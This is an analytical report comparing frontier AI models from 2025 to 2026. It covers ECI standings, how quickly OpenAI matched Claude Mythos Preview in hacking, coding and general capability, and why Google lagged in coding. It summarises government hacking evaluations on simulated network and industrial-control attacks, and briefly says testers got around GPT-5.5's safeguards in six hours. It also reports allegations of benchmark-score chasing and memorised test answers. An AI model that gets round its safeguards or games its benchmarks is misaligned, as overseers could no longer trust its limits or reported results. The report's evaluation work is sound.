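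The seven months from August 2025 to March 2026 show the same pattern in more detail. GPT-5 gave OpenAI a clear overall lead on 7 August, with an ECI score of 150, 5.6 points above Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the gap to 3 points at the end of September, and GPT-5 Pro raised OpenAI's best score slightly in October. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored a little lower than GPT-5.

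Three rivals then released models within eight days: xAI's Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Gemini 3 Pro took the overall lead, and Opus 4.5 scored 3.1 points lower. But Opus 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* lists it at 79.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 77.4%. That is a difference of nine problems out of 500, which is weak evidence that Anthropic's model was better at coding.

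METR's time horizons are stronger evidence that the ranking depended on the task. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had almost identical scores on the ECI, a general index (149.97 and 150). But Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, was about twice as long as GPT-5's.

OpenAI regained the overall lead on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which is 1.2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the ECI in the September scores. Anthropic may still have been ahead on long software tasks, but METR's comparison doesn't establish this, because it is uncertain and uses the older GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

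Two weeks later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 154.6, slightly below GPT-5.2 Pro's score in December. On 5 March OpenAI extended its overall lead with GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6. Over those seven months Google gained and lost first place on the ECI, while Anthropic never held it despite its results in coding. Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

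### The lead since June 2026

Fable 5 led for an unusually long time, but its rivals were only slightly behind throughout. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.4 points of it on 9 July, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 came within 0.9 points on 24 July. Fable 5 stayed in front because progress at the frontier was slow. The best score rose by only 0.8 points from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro in April to 1 September, whereas Epoch's trend implied a rise of about 5.

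OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then set a new ECI record in September, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. On the Intelligence Index, another composite measure, Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on 9 September, with both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra used fewer output tokens, about 27,000 per task compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1.

Later leads may be harder to measure because Astra's scores leave little or no room for improvement on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. MindStudio reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard interface, so that result also depends on the harness.

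In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and these two models now top the ECI. The original Astra therefore lost its lead by 17 November, after about ten weeks. Adding these releases to the September list gives at least 19 changes in the lead since GPT-4.

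## How quickly did OpenAI match Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 selected organisations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, predicted at the time that other AI companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). His forecast was mainly about cybersecurity, and it put the earliest match at 7 October 2026.

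OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview, and the first independent comparison found the two models about equally good at hacking. A newer version of Mythos Preview then outperformed GPT-5.5 in tests. OpenAI probably needed three to five months to catch up in cybersecurity, which is still less than Anthropic's minimum of six months.

### The first tests found a tie

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 short hacking challenges at four difficulty levels, in which a model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. It also runs The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

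The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at the expert-level challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, and no other model had finished it.

Neither difference means much. The safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 includes AISI's pre-launch results, in which the model scored 66.7% on the expert challenges, plus or minus 15.9 percentage points. The same margin around 71.4% would give a range of roughly 56% to 87%. The published percentages and margins fit a set of 21 expert challenges with five attempts at each. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview in 105 attempts.

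Even the order of the two models depends on which results are used. Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which would put it ahead of either of GPT-5.5's scores. The simulation doesn't settle the order either, because two models that each had a one-in-four chance of finishing each attempt would still differ by at least one completion in about four out of five such comparisons.

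Finishing the simulation was also a smaller advance than it sounds, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, according to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results from May 2026. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps, Mythos Preview 22, and GPT-5.5 almost as many as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview, so it might have come out ahead if AISI had given both models the same dollar budget.

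The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. Within those limits, the results suggested that the forecast had failed almost immediately. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

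### The tie was with an early version

AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The organisations that received the model on 7 April got a later and much stronger checkpoint, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). GPT-5.5 had therefore tied with a weaker version than the one Anthropic had released.

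AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the earlier one. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before, and GPT-5.5 had failed every time.

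According to the same AISI report, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times. OpenAI's launch report put the count at one and The Decoder put it at two, another example of how much these counts vary.

Ten attempts are too few to establish which model is better. If the two were equally good, chance would give Mythos Preview six or more of their nine combined completions of The Last Ones almost one time in five, and all three completions of Cooling Tower about one time in ten. But both results favour Mythos Preview, as does a broader set of tests that Epoch AI analysed in June.

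AISI's shorter challenges could no longer show this kind of difference. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, but solved the sixth every time only without the limit.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one score using a modified version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It then drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and calculated how far ahead of the line each new model was.

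Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview reached in April the level that the trend line projects for early November, while GPT-5.5 reached the level projected for late July. GPT-5.5 was therefore behind by about three and a half months of normal progress, but the intervals overlap, so the gap could be much smaller.

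This contradicts *How good is Mythos?*, which pooled the cyber tests available in early May and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Even the top of its range for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The earlier analysis had to rely on AISI's results for the early checkpoint, and it gave particular weight to CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash a program given a description of a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

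*How good is Mythos?* treated CyberGym as a test with plenty of room for higher scores, which made the near-tie its best evidence against a big jump. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is saturated. Frontier models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts, but CyberGym counts only the flaw in the description, which its instructions don't make clear, so many of the remaining failures may come from misunderstanding the task. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, had more room for higher scores and showed large gains for Mythos Preview.

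Epoch AI's explanation is persuasive, but one result fits it less well. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks from the security firm Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 26%. Both scores are far from the maximum, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable. The size of Mythos Preview's lead varied from test to test.

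The index also mostly measures one skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and it thinks earlier models were already very good at this. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools. OpenAI may therefore have had little to match in finding flaws.

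### When OpenAI caught up in cybersecurity

OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-5.5 had not yet matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI had it search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software for days at a time, and it never produced a complete working attack of critical severity. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser and could write attacks that exploited them. The two companies didn't run the same test, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

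OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, is the earliest plausible match for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that it succeeded on 30.3% of the tasks in ExploitGym, compared with 28.4% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the general-release version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. But if Fable 5's classifiers were active during the test, its score understates what the model can do without them.

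The evidence that GPT-6 Astra matched Mythos Preview is much stronger. OpenAI announced Astra in early September. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so it at least equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI also built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws reported between June and August, in case its models had seen the older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol only 5.5%, which suggests that Sol's results on the older flaws overstated its ability.

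OpenAI therefore caught up 93 days after Anthropic's forecast if Sol counts as a match, or 149 days after it if only Astra does. Epoch AI's index implies a similar date, since a developer three and a half months behind in late April would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early August if it improved at the usual rate. The forecast's six-month minimum for cybersecurity was too long by at least a month, but by less than the five and a half months that the first tests implied.

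These dates are for the models' underlying abilities, which safeguards limited for customers. OpenAI tested Astra without its usual safeguards, but the public version refused advanced hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, but The Decoder reported that AISI developed a way around them in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

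### Coding

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview at ordinary programming in 16 days, judging by the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Mythos Preview 82%. Anthropic's forecast did not cover ordinary programming.

On SWE-bench Pro, however, which tests models on real software engineering problems, GPT-5.5 did not match Mythos Preview. It scored 58.6%, against 77.8% for Mythos Preview, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The gap is about 140 of the test's 731 problems, far too many to be chance. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on this benchmark, the model's best result on any test rated reliable in that analysis.

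Some of that lead may come from memorisation, because the problems are from public software projects and a model's training data may include the solutions. Anthropic used an AI judge to estimate how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorised each solution, and the median estimate for SWE-bench Pro was 42%. Either the training data contained many of the answers or the judge was unreliable.

Mythos Preview's score on the older SWE-bench Verified is another reason to suspect memorisation. OpenAI found in February that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems were so flawed that even a perfect programmer might fail them. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved more than half of the flawed problems. Anthropic maintains that memorisation is not the main reason for the model's gains.

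Later tests avoid some of these problems, but they compare OpenAI's models with Fable 5. Fable 5 is a reasonable substitute for Mythos Preview in coding, since it scored only 2.5 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The scores below are from the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

| Coding test | Claude Fable 5 (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 44.5% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
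| DeepSWE 1.1 | 69.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.5% | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index 1.4 | 67.2 | 65.1 | 67.0 |

Sol beat Fable 5 on only one of the five tests. Astra won clearly on two and was within half a point on the other three. OpenAI had given Astra extra instructions about clean code for the FrontierCode tests, so those near-ties may slightly overstate its performance.

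By then Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. It tied with Astra at 62 on a revised version of the Coding Agent Index on 9 September, according to Artificial Analysis, although Astra cost about 40% less per task.

OpenAI took between 16 days and five months to match Claude Mythos Preview in coding, depending on the test. It took less than six months on every measure with results for both companies. It is unclear whether OpenAI has matched Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI's table for Astra does not include that test.

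### General capability

Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, but *How good is Mythos?* estimated one in three ways. Running Epoch AI's code on the benchmark results Anthropic had published gave 160.35. Converting the score from Anthropic's version of the index gave 161. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests gave 161.5, which would put the model about two months ahead of the trend.

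GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day as the standard GPT-5.5, scores 161.7 in Epoch AI's September table. The estimates for Mythos Preview use an earlier version of the index, so differences of less than a point are meaningless, but OpenAI's best model had evidently matched Mythos Preview within 16 days.

The standard GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, about two to three points less than Mythos Preview. At 14 points a year, that is six to 11 weeks of progress. OpenAI's first standard model in Mythos Preview's range was GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1 and came out 11 weeks after GPT-5.5. The forecast is therefore least accurate on general capability, where OpenAI matched Mythos Preview after 16 days if the Pro version counts and after 93 days if it doesn't.

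The two developers stayed close enough that small changes in measurement could reverse their order. Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, five points below Fable 5.1, as the blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted on 3 September. Astra also scored about one point below the older Fable 5. Six days later, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on a revised version of the index.

Results on individual tests were just as mixed. Astra scored 97.6% to Fable 5's 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, it scored 57.2% to Fable 5's 63.8% when both could use tools.

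### Why six months was too long

The forecast was reasonable for a typical rival. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, a developer on the trend would match it in early November, a month into Anthropic's window. But OpenAI was also ahead of the trend, and on the day of the forecast Axios reported that it was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies.

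Anthropic's jump also looked larger when compared only with the company's own models. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of the trend for those models, which had been behind OpenAI's. Before the announcement, OpenAI's best public model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 3.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. Much of the jump therefore closed that gap, and Mythos Preview ended up only two to three points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, a lead of seven to 11 weeks at the usual rate of progress.

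The estimate may prove more accurate for developers other than OpenAI. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders on 28 October, three weeks after Anthropic's window opened.

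## How did Google fall behind in coding, and how far did it catch up?

Google did not match Claude Mythos Preview as quickly as OpenAI did, even though it designs its own AI chips, can pay for training out of advertising income, and began 2026 with some of the best-known researchers in the field. It went more than seven months without a new flagship model, and announced Gemini 4 Argon 176 days after Mythos Preview. Google briefly led a general index again in the autumn, but it still trailed Anthropic in independent programming tests.

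### From first place to a missed deadline

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In the company's own comparison with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its previous model, Gemini 3 Pro came first on 19 of the 20 benchmarks, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. It also led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by three points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red", and OpenAI soon responded with GPT-5.2.

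Coding was already a weak spot for Google. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collected the developers' own scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, GPT-5.2 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 80.9%, which put Google behind Anthropic by roughly two dozen of the test's 500 problems. The three models were nearly level on a general index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the revised Intelligence Index gave GPT-5.2 50 points, Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48 in January 2026.

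Google caught up again in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model scored 57 on the index, four points more than Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked first in six of ten categories, including agentic coding. But it was slightly behind GPT-5.2 Pro on the ECI, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* noted that it trailed on some measures of agentic behaviour and in user preference rankings.

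Google's next flagship was meant to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. At its developer conference on 19 May, Google said it would roll the model out in June, according to Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*. It did not release the model that month. In late June, Google changed the training data to improve the model's coding, but the results disappointed, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in CNA's *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*. By the start of October, Google had abandoned the model, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in an article carried as Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. An analyst quoted there said a training run for such a model could cost up to $400 million.

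Google therefore announced no new model above its smaller Flash class for 223 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that time OpenAI and Anthropic released at least ten new models between them.

### What Google acknowledged and what insiders reported

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has publicly conceded that the company was "a bit behind" on agentic coding, as Southern reported. He also told Wall Street analysts in July that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure because it didn't have enough of its own AI chips, called TPUs, to train models and serve consumers and businesses. Google's only comment on the delay itself was that it was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners and talking to the US government. It denied being slow, saying it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models".

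Nearly everything else about the causes comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former employees for its July report. According to Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026), they said that several teams, in Google Cloud, Android and the AI lab Google DeepMind, were each building their own coding tools, and that preparing a release involved several layers of stakeholders. Digital Trends' *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* reports that, according to former employees, Google also limited experiments by at first restricting the use of Gemini for writing software. Google told Bloomberg that its policies had since changed and that AI now generated about 75% of its production code.

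Reuters interviewed seven people separately for *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, which The Indian Express carried. Two said a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with too few resources. Four blamed bureaucracy for slower releases. Google declined to comment on these claims.

The Bloomberg and Reuters accounts support each other on bureaucracy and computing power. The many other articles about the delay add little, since most summarise Bloomberg. Employees who talk to reporters may be unusually dissatisfied, and few can have seen the whole company.

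### The push to recover

By April, DeepMind had formed a team under Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran pretraining for Gemini, to work on long programming tasks such as writing new software from scratch. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in an internal memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". Brin required every Gemini engineer to use Google's internal agents for complex tasks, and the company ranked teams by how much they used its coding tool, Jetski.

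Employees told Bloomberg that some DeepMind staff were using Claude Code at the time because they found Google's models too weak for coding. Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic’s Claude Code amid internal challenges* also quotes Google's reply that it had seen "tremendous adoption" of its internal tools. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google's chief AI architect, was meanwhile combining those tools into a single system built around Antigravity.

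On 5 August Google made Kavukcuoglu head of DeepMind, replacing Demis Hassabis, who became its chair. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical leaders, left to start a company. The next day *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was in talks with Mechanize, a startup that trains AI agents to write software. The reported price was more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million for each of its roughly 35 employees. By October the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who had been working on the coding push in April, had also left Google.

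Google kept improving its Flash models while the flagship stalled. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out in July and scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index, according to a chart Willison described in early August. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed in early September. Some employees told Mint that Google engineers who compared it with Anthropic's Opus inside Jetski preferred Google's model.

3.8 Flash did less well in outside tests. On the Coding Agent Index, which combines several programming benchmarks, it scored 59 in Google's harness, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70 in Claude Code, according to Artificial Analysis' *Antigravity SDKとClaude Code*. The difference was 5 percentage points on DeepSWE and 8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-6 Astra's score in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was also 8 points higher than Flash's. Flash is a cheaper class of model, so Google wasn't presenting it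 as equal to either, but it was the best coding model Google sold. The engineers' preference doesn't contradict these scores, because they compared Flash with Opus rather than Fable and used Google's own tool.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It gave selected users access first, then released the model generally on 13 October. In Google's own table, Argon ranked first outright on 13 of 19 benchmarks.

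In Artificial Analysis's own tests, Argon and GPT-6 Astra nearly tied for second place among developers, scoring 52.6 and 52.7 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 57.6. These scores and a developer's own table can both be right, because the developer chooses which benchmarks to include. A model can also win most of those benchmarks narrowly and still have a lower average on another set.

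The size of Google's improvement is easier to measure than its rank. On the version of the index in use that day, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30, Gemini 3.8 Flash 41 and Argon 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon therefore gained 23 points over the old flagship, and Flash had already achieved nearly half of that gain. On Terminal-Bench 4, the command-line test, Argon scored 57%, up from about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was still 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra, 3 behind Opus 5.5 and 7 behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

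Argon's overall tie with Astra was also partly due to caution. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, was 15%, compared with 51% for Astra. Astra answered more questions correctly, 63% to Argon's 50%. Argon's caution is useful to many people, but it is a different skill from writing software.

In a Bloomberg article carried by Business Standard in early October, people with direct access to the project said that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when staff used it. They said it struggled with certain coding tasks, and one named front-end design, which determines how an app or website looks and feels. Two people thought Google had been "benchmaxxing", or pursuing good scores at the expense of a useful product.

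Google denied that Gemini 4 was underperforming in coding. Another anonymous employee told Bloomberg that rigorous internal tests had found no such weakness and that there was "large consensus" inside Google that the model was at the frontier. Kavukcuoglu had said the week before that it was "a certainty that we are always gonna be at the frontier", which expresses confidence but is not evidence about coding.

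The critics' account is plausible because benchmark scores overstate most models' usefulness in messy work. The report is fair evidence that Gemini 4 disappointed some of its users. But nobody has published the employees' tasks or how rival models did on them, so it is weak evidence that Claude or GPT-6 would have disappointed those users less.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Four weeks later, on 28 October, Google gave selected cyber defenders a stronger model, Carbon, which put it first on a major general index again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Carbon scored 59 on a new version of the Intelligence Index, one point more than Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra.

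Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported that Google also claimed first place for Carbon in nearly every individual category, including agentic coding. In programming, however, Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon below Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code. Carbon came first in four of the index's nine evaluations.

Carbon also held second place on SemiAnalysis's GDPx only narrowly, leading GPT-6 Astra by the equivalent of fewer than three of the 206 tasks. According to Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon*, it fell behind Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when the fields where safety filters intervened were excluded, so part of its high rank came from rivals' refusals.

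Carbon led the Intelligence Index only briefly. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google put Carbon on general release the next day, but Franzen noted that Fable had already taken the lead, so paying customers never had access to Carbon while it was in first place. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra also passed Carbon, scoring 62 to its 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

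The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 shrinks from five points to two at the lower effort setting that Mowshowitz compared. Carbon also beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of tasks in business applications. TecAdmin found those scores in a table from Anthropic, which competes with Google and has no reason to favor it. But Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are ahead of Google's models on the ECI.

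Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. SemiAnalysis called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated" in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). SemiAnalysis also ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx but judged it bad at software engineering, so Google may be closer to OpenAI in coding than the general scores suggest.

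### Google's delay in days

The table counts from the day Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations and from the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

| Google release | Date (2026) | Days after Mythos Preview (7 April) | Days after GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, announced | 30 September | 176 | 27 |
| Argon, general release | 13 October | 189 | 40 |
| Carbon, restricted release | 28 October | 204 | 55 |
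| Carbon, general release | 10 November | 217 | 68 |

Google's Argon matched Astra, OpenAI's best model, on the Intelligence Index 27 days after Astra came out. Their scores were a tenth of a point apart, and Argon nearly matched Astra on Terminal-Bench 4 as well. Customers got access to Argon 40 days after Astra's release. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was still five points ahead on the Intelligence Index. Training a large model takes months, so Google must have begun work on Argon well before Astra came out.

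In coding, the 176 days are the better measure of how long Google took to reach the level of Mythos Preview. The evidence is indirect because it again uses Claude Fable 5 as a stand-in for Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported 44.5% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below the 57% that Artificial Analysis measured for Argon. The two testers' scores for Astra were only about a point apart, so differences in test setup are unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash had not reached that level a few weeks earlier. It scored 8 points below Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index.

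Google took nearly six months, while OpenAI had taken between 16 days and five months, depending on the test. Counting only general releases shortens Google's wait to 126 days, from Fable 5's release on 9 June to Argon's.

It is less clear whether Google had also matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity by then. Argon and Carbon beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on some of the cybersecurity tasks in GDPx, but this is a poor comparison of underlying ability because the rivals' models have safety filters.

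Carbon scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, at least 28 days after Opus 5.5 became available. It did not match Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's programming tests.

### Which explanation fits the record?

Google already had its bureaucracy, billions of users and broad research programme when it took the lead in November 2025, so none of these alone can explain why it fell behind between February and June 2026. But coding became the main area of competition that year, and a weakness that had lost Google a few points on one benchmark now affected how customers and its own engineers judged the whole model.

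That makes research priorities a more likely explanation. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other models, according to The Decoder. Google kept pursuing a wider range of projects than its rivals, and its executives counted video generation among the areas where it was at the frontier, The Indian Express reported. After Google made coding a priority in April, its results improved greatly within six months. But rivals' scores were also rising quickly. OpenAI gained more than 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 between July and September, so the new priority can't explain all of Google's gain.

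The main evidence that organisational problems held Google back is the 223 days it went without a new flagship. Slow approvals could cause such a gap, but so could a model that wasn't good enough to release, and the failed data update in June suggests the latter. The change of leadership in August probably had little to do with the recovery, because Argon followed only 56 days later and Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year. Unifying Google's coding tools in the spring is more likely to have helped, but it coincided with the new team and Brin's orders, so their effects are impossible to separate.

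Digital Trends puts more weight on Google's size, because a major Gemini release eventually has to work in Search, Maps, Android and dozens of other products. But Meta also serves billions of people, and its models were ahead of Google's in coding by July, according to the same article. Google also released three Gemini 4 models in nine days in November without dropping any of those products.

Google's users may also have slowed it by competing for chips. Although Google owned an enormous number of chips, it may not have had enough free to train a coding model. Pichai's remarks to analysts confirm that training and products drew on the same limited supply, and a Reuters source described tension between DeepMind and the cloud division over how to divide it.

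## How far behind are Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the open-weight developers?

Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within about three months of the leaders on general indexes in the second half of 2026. Amazon was about six months behind. Microsoft's position is harder to judge because the evidence for its newest coding model comes mostly from its own tests. These developers can be further behind in coding than on general indexes.

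### xAI

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, looked almost level with the leaders in the summer. Its Grok 4.5 scored 76 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index then in use, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). That equalled GPT-5.5 and was one point below Claude Fable 5, with each model running in its developer's own harness. On DeepSWE 1.1, however, Grok 4.5 scored 53% and Fable 5 scored 70%.

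Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and one point less than Fable 5, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). xAI therefore reached that level 34 days after OpenAI and 64 days after Anthropic.

Although Grok 4.6 tied with Sol, it was far behind in agentic coding. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) later showed that it scored 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with Sol's 37.3%. Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, closed that gap with 38.0%. But Anthropic's Fable 5, a June model, had scored 44.5% in OpenAI's table, so xAI reached the 38% level at least 104 days after Anthropic.

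Grok 4.8, the unreleased successor to Grok 4.7, will probably not take the lead either. On 10 November, a user on X asked Elon Musk how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5. Musk replied "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He gave no scores, but he had little reason to understate how good his own product was. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier, on 22 September.

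Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months. If he is right, xAI will reach that level 110 to 141 days after Anthropic. His schedules have slipped before. In mid-November he promised one or two more weeks of refinement for Grok 4.8, and Schock noted on 6 December that this period had passed without a release.

xAI's parent company will also go on selling a rival's models. On 2 December, OpenAI dropped its plan to withdraw from Grok Build and agreed to offer GPT-6.2 Astra there, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

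### Meta

Meta caught up after starting much further behind. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the Intelligence Index in April 2025. A year later, its Muse Spark scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta conceded that Muse Spark was still weak at coding and long agentic tasks.

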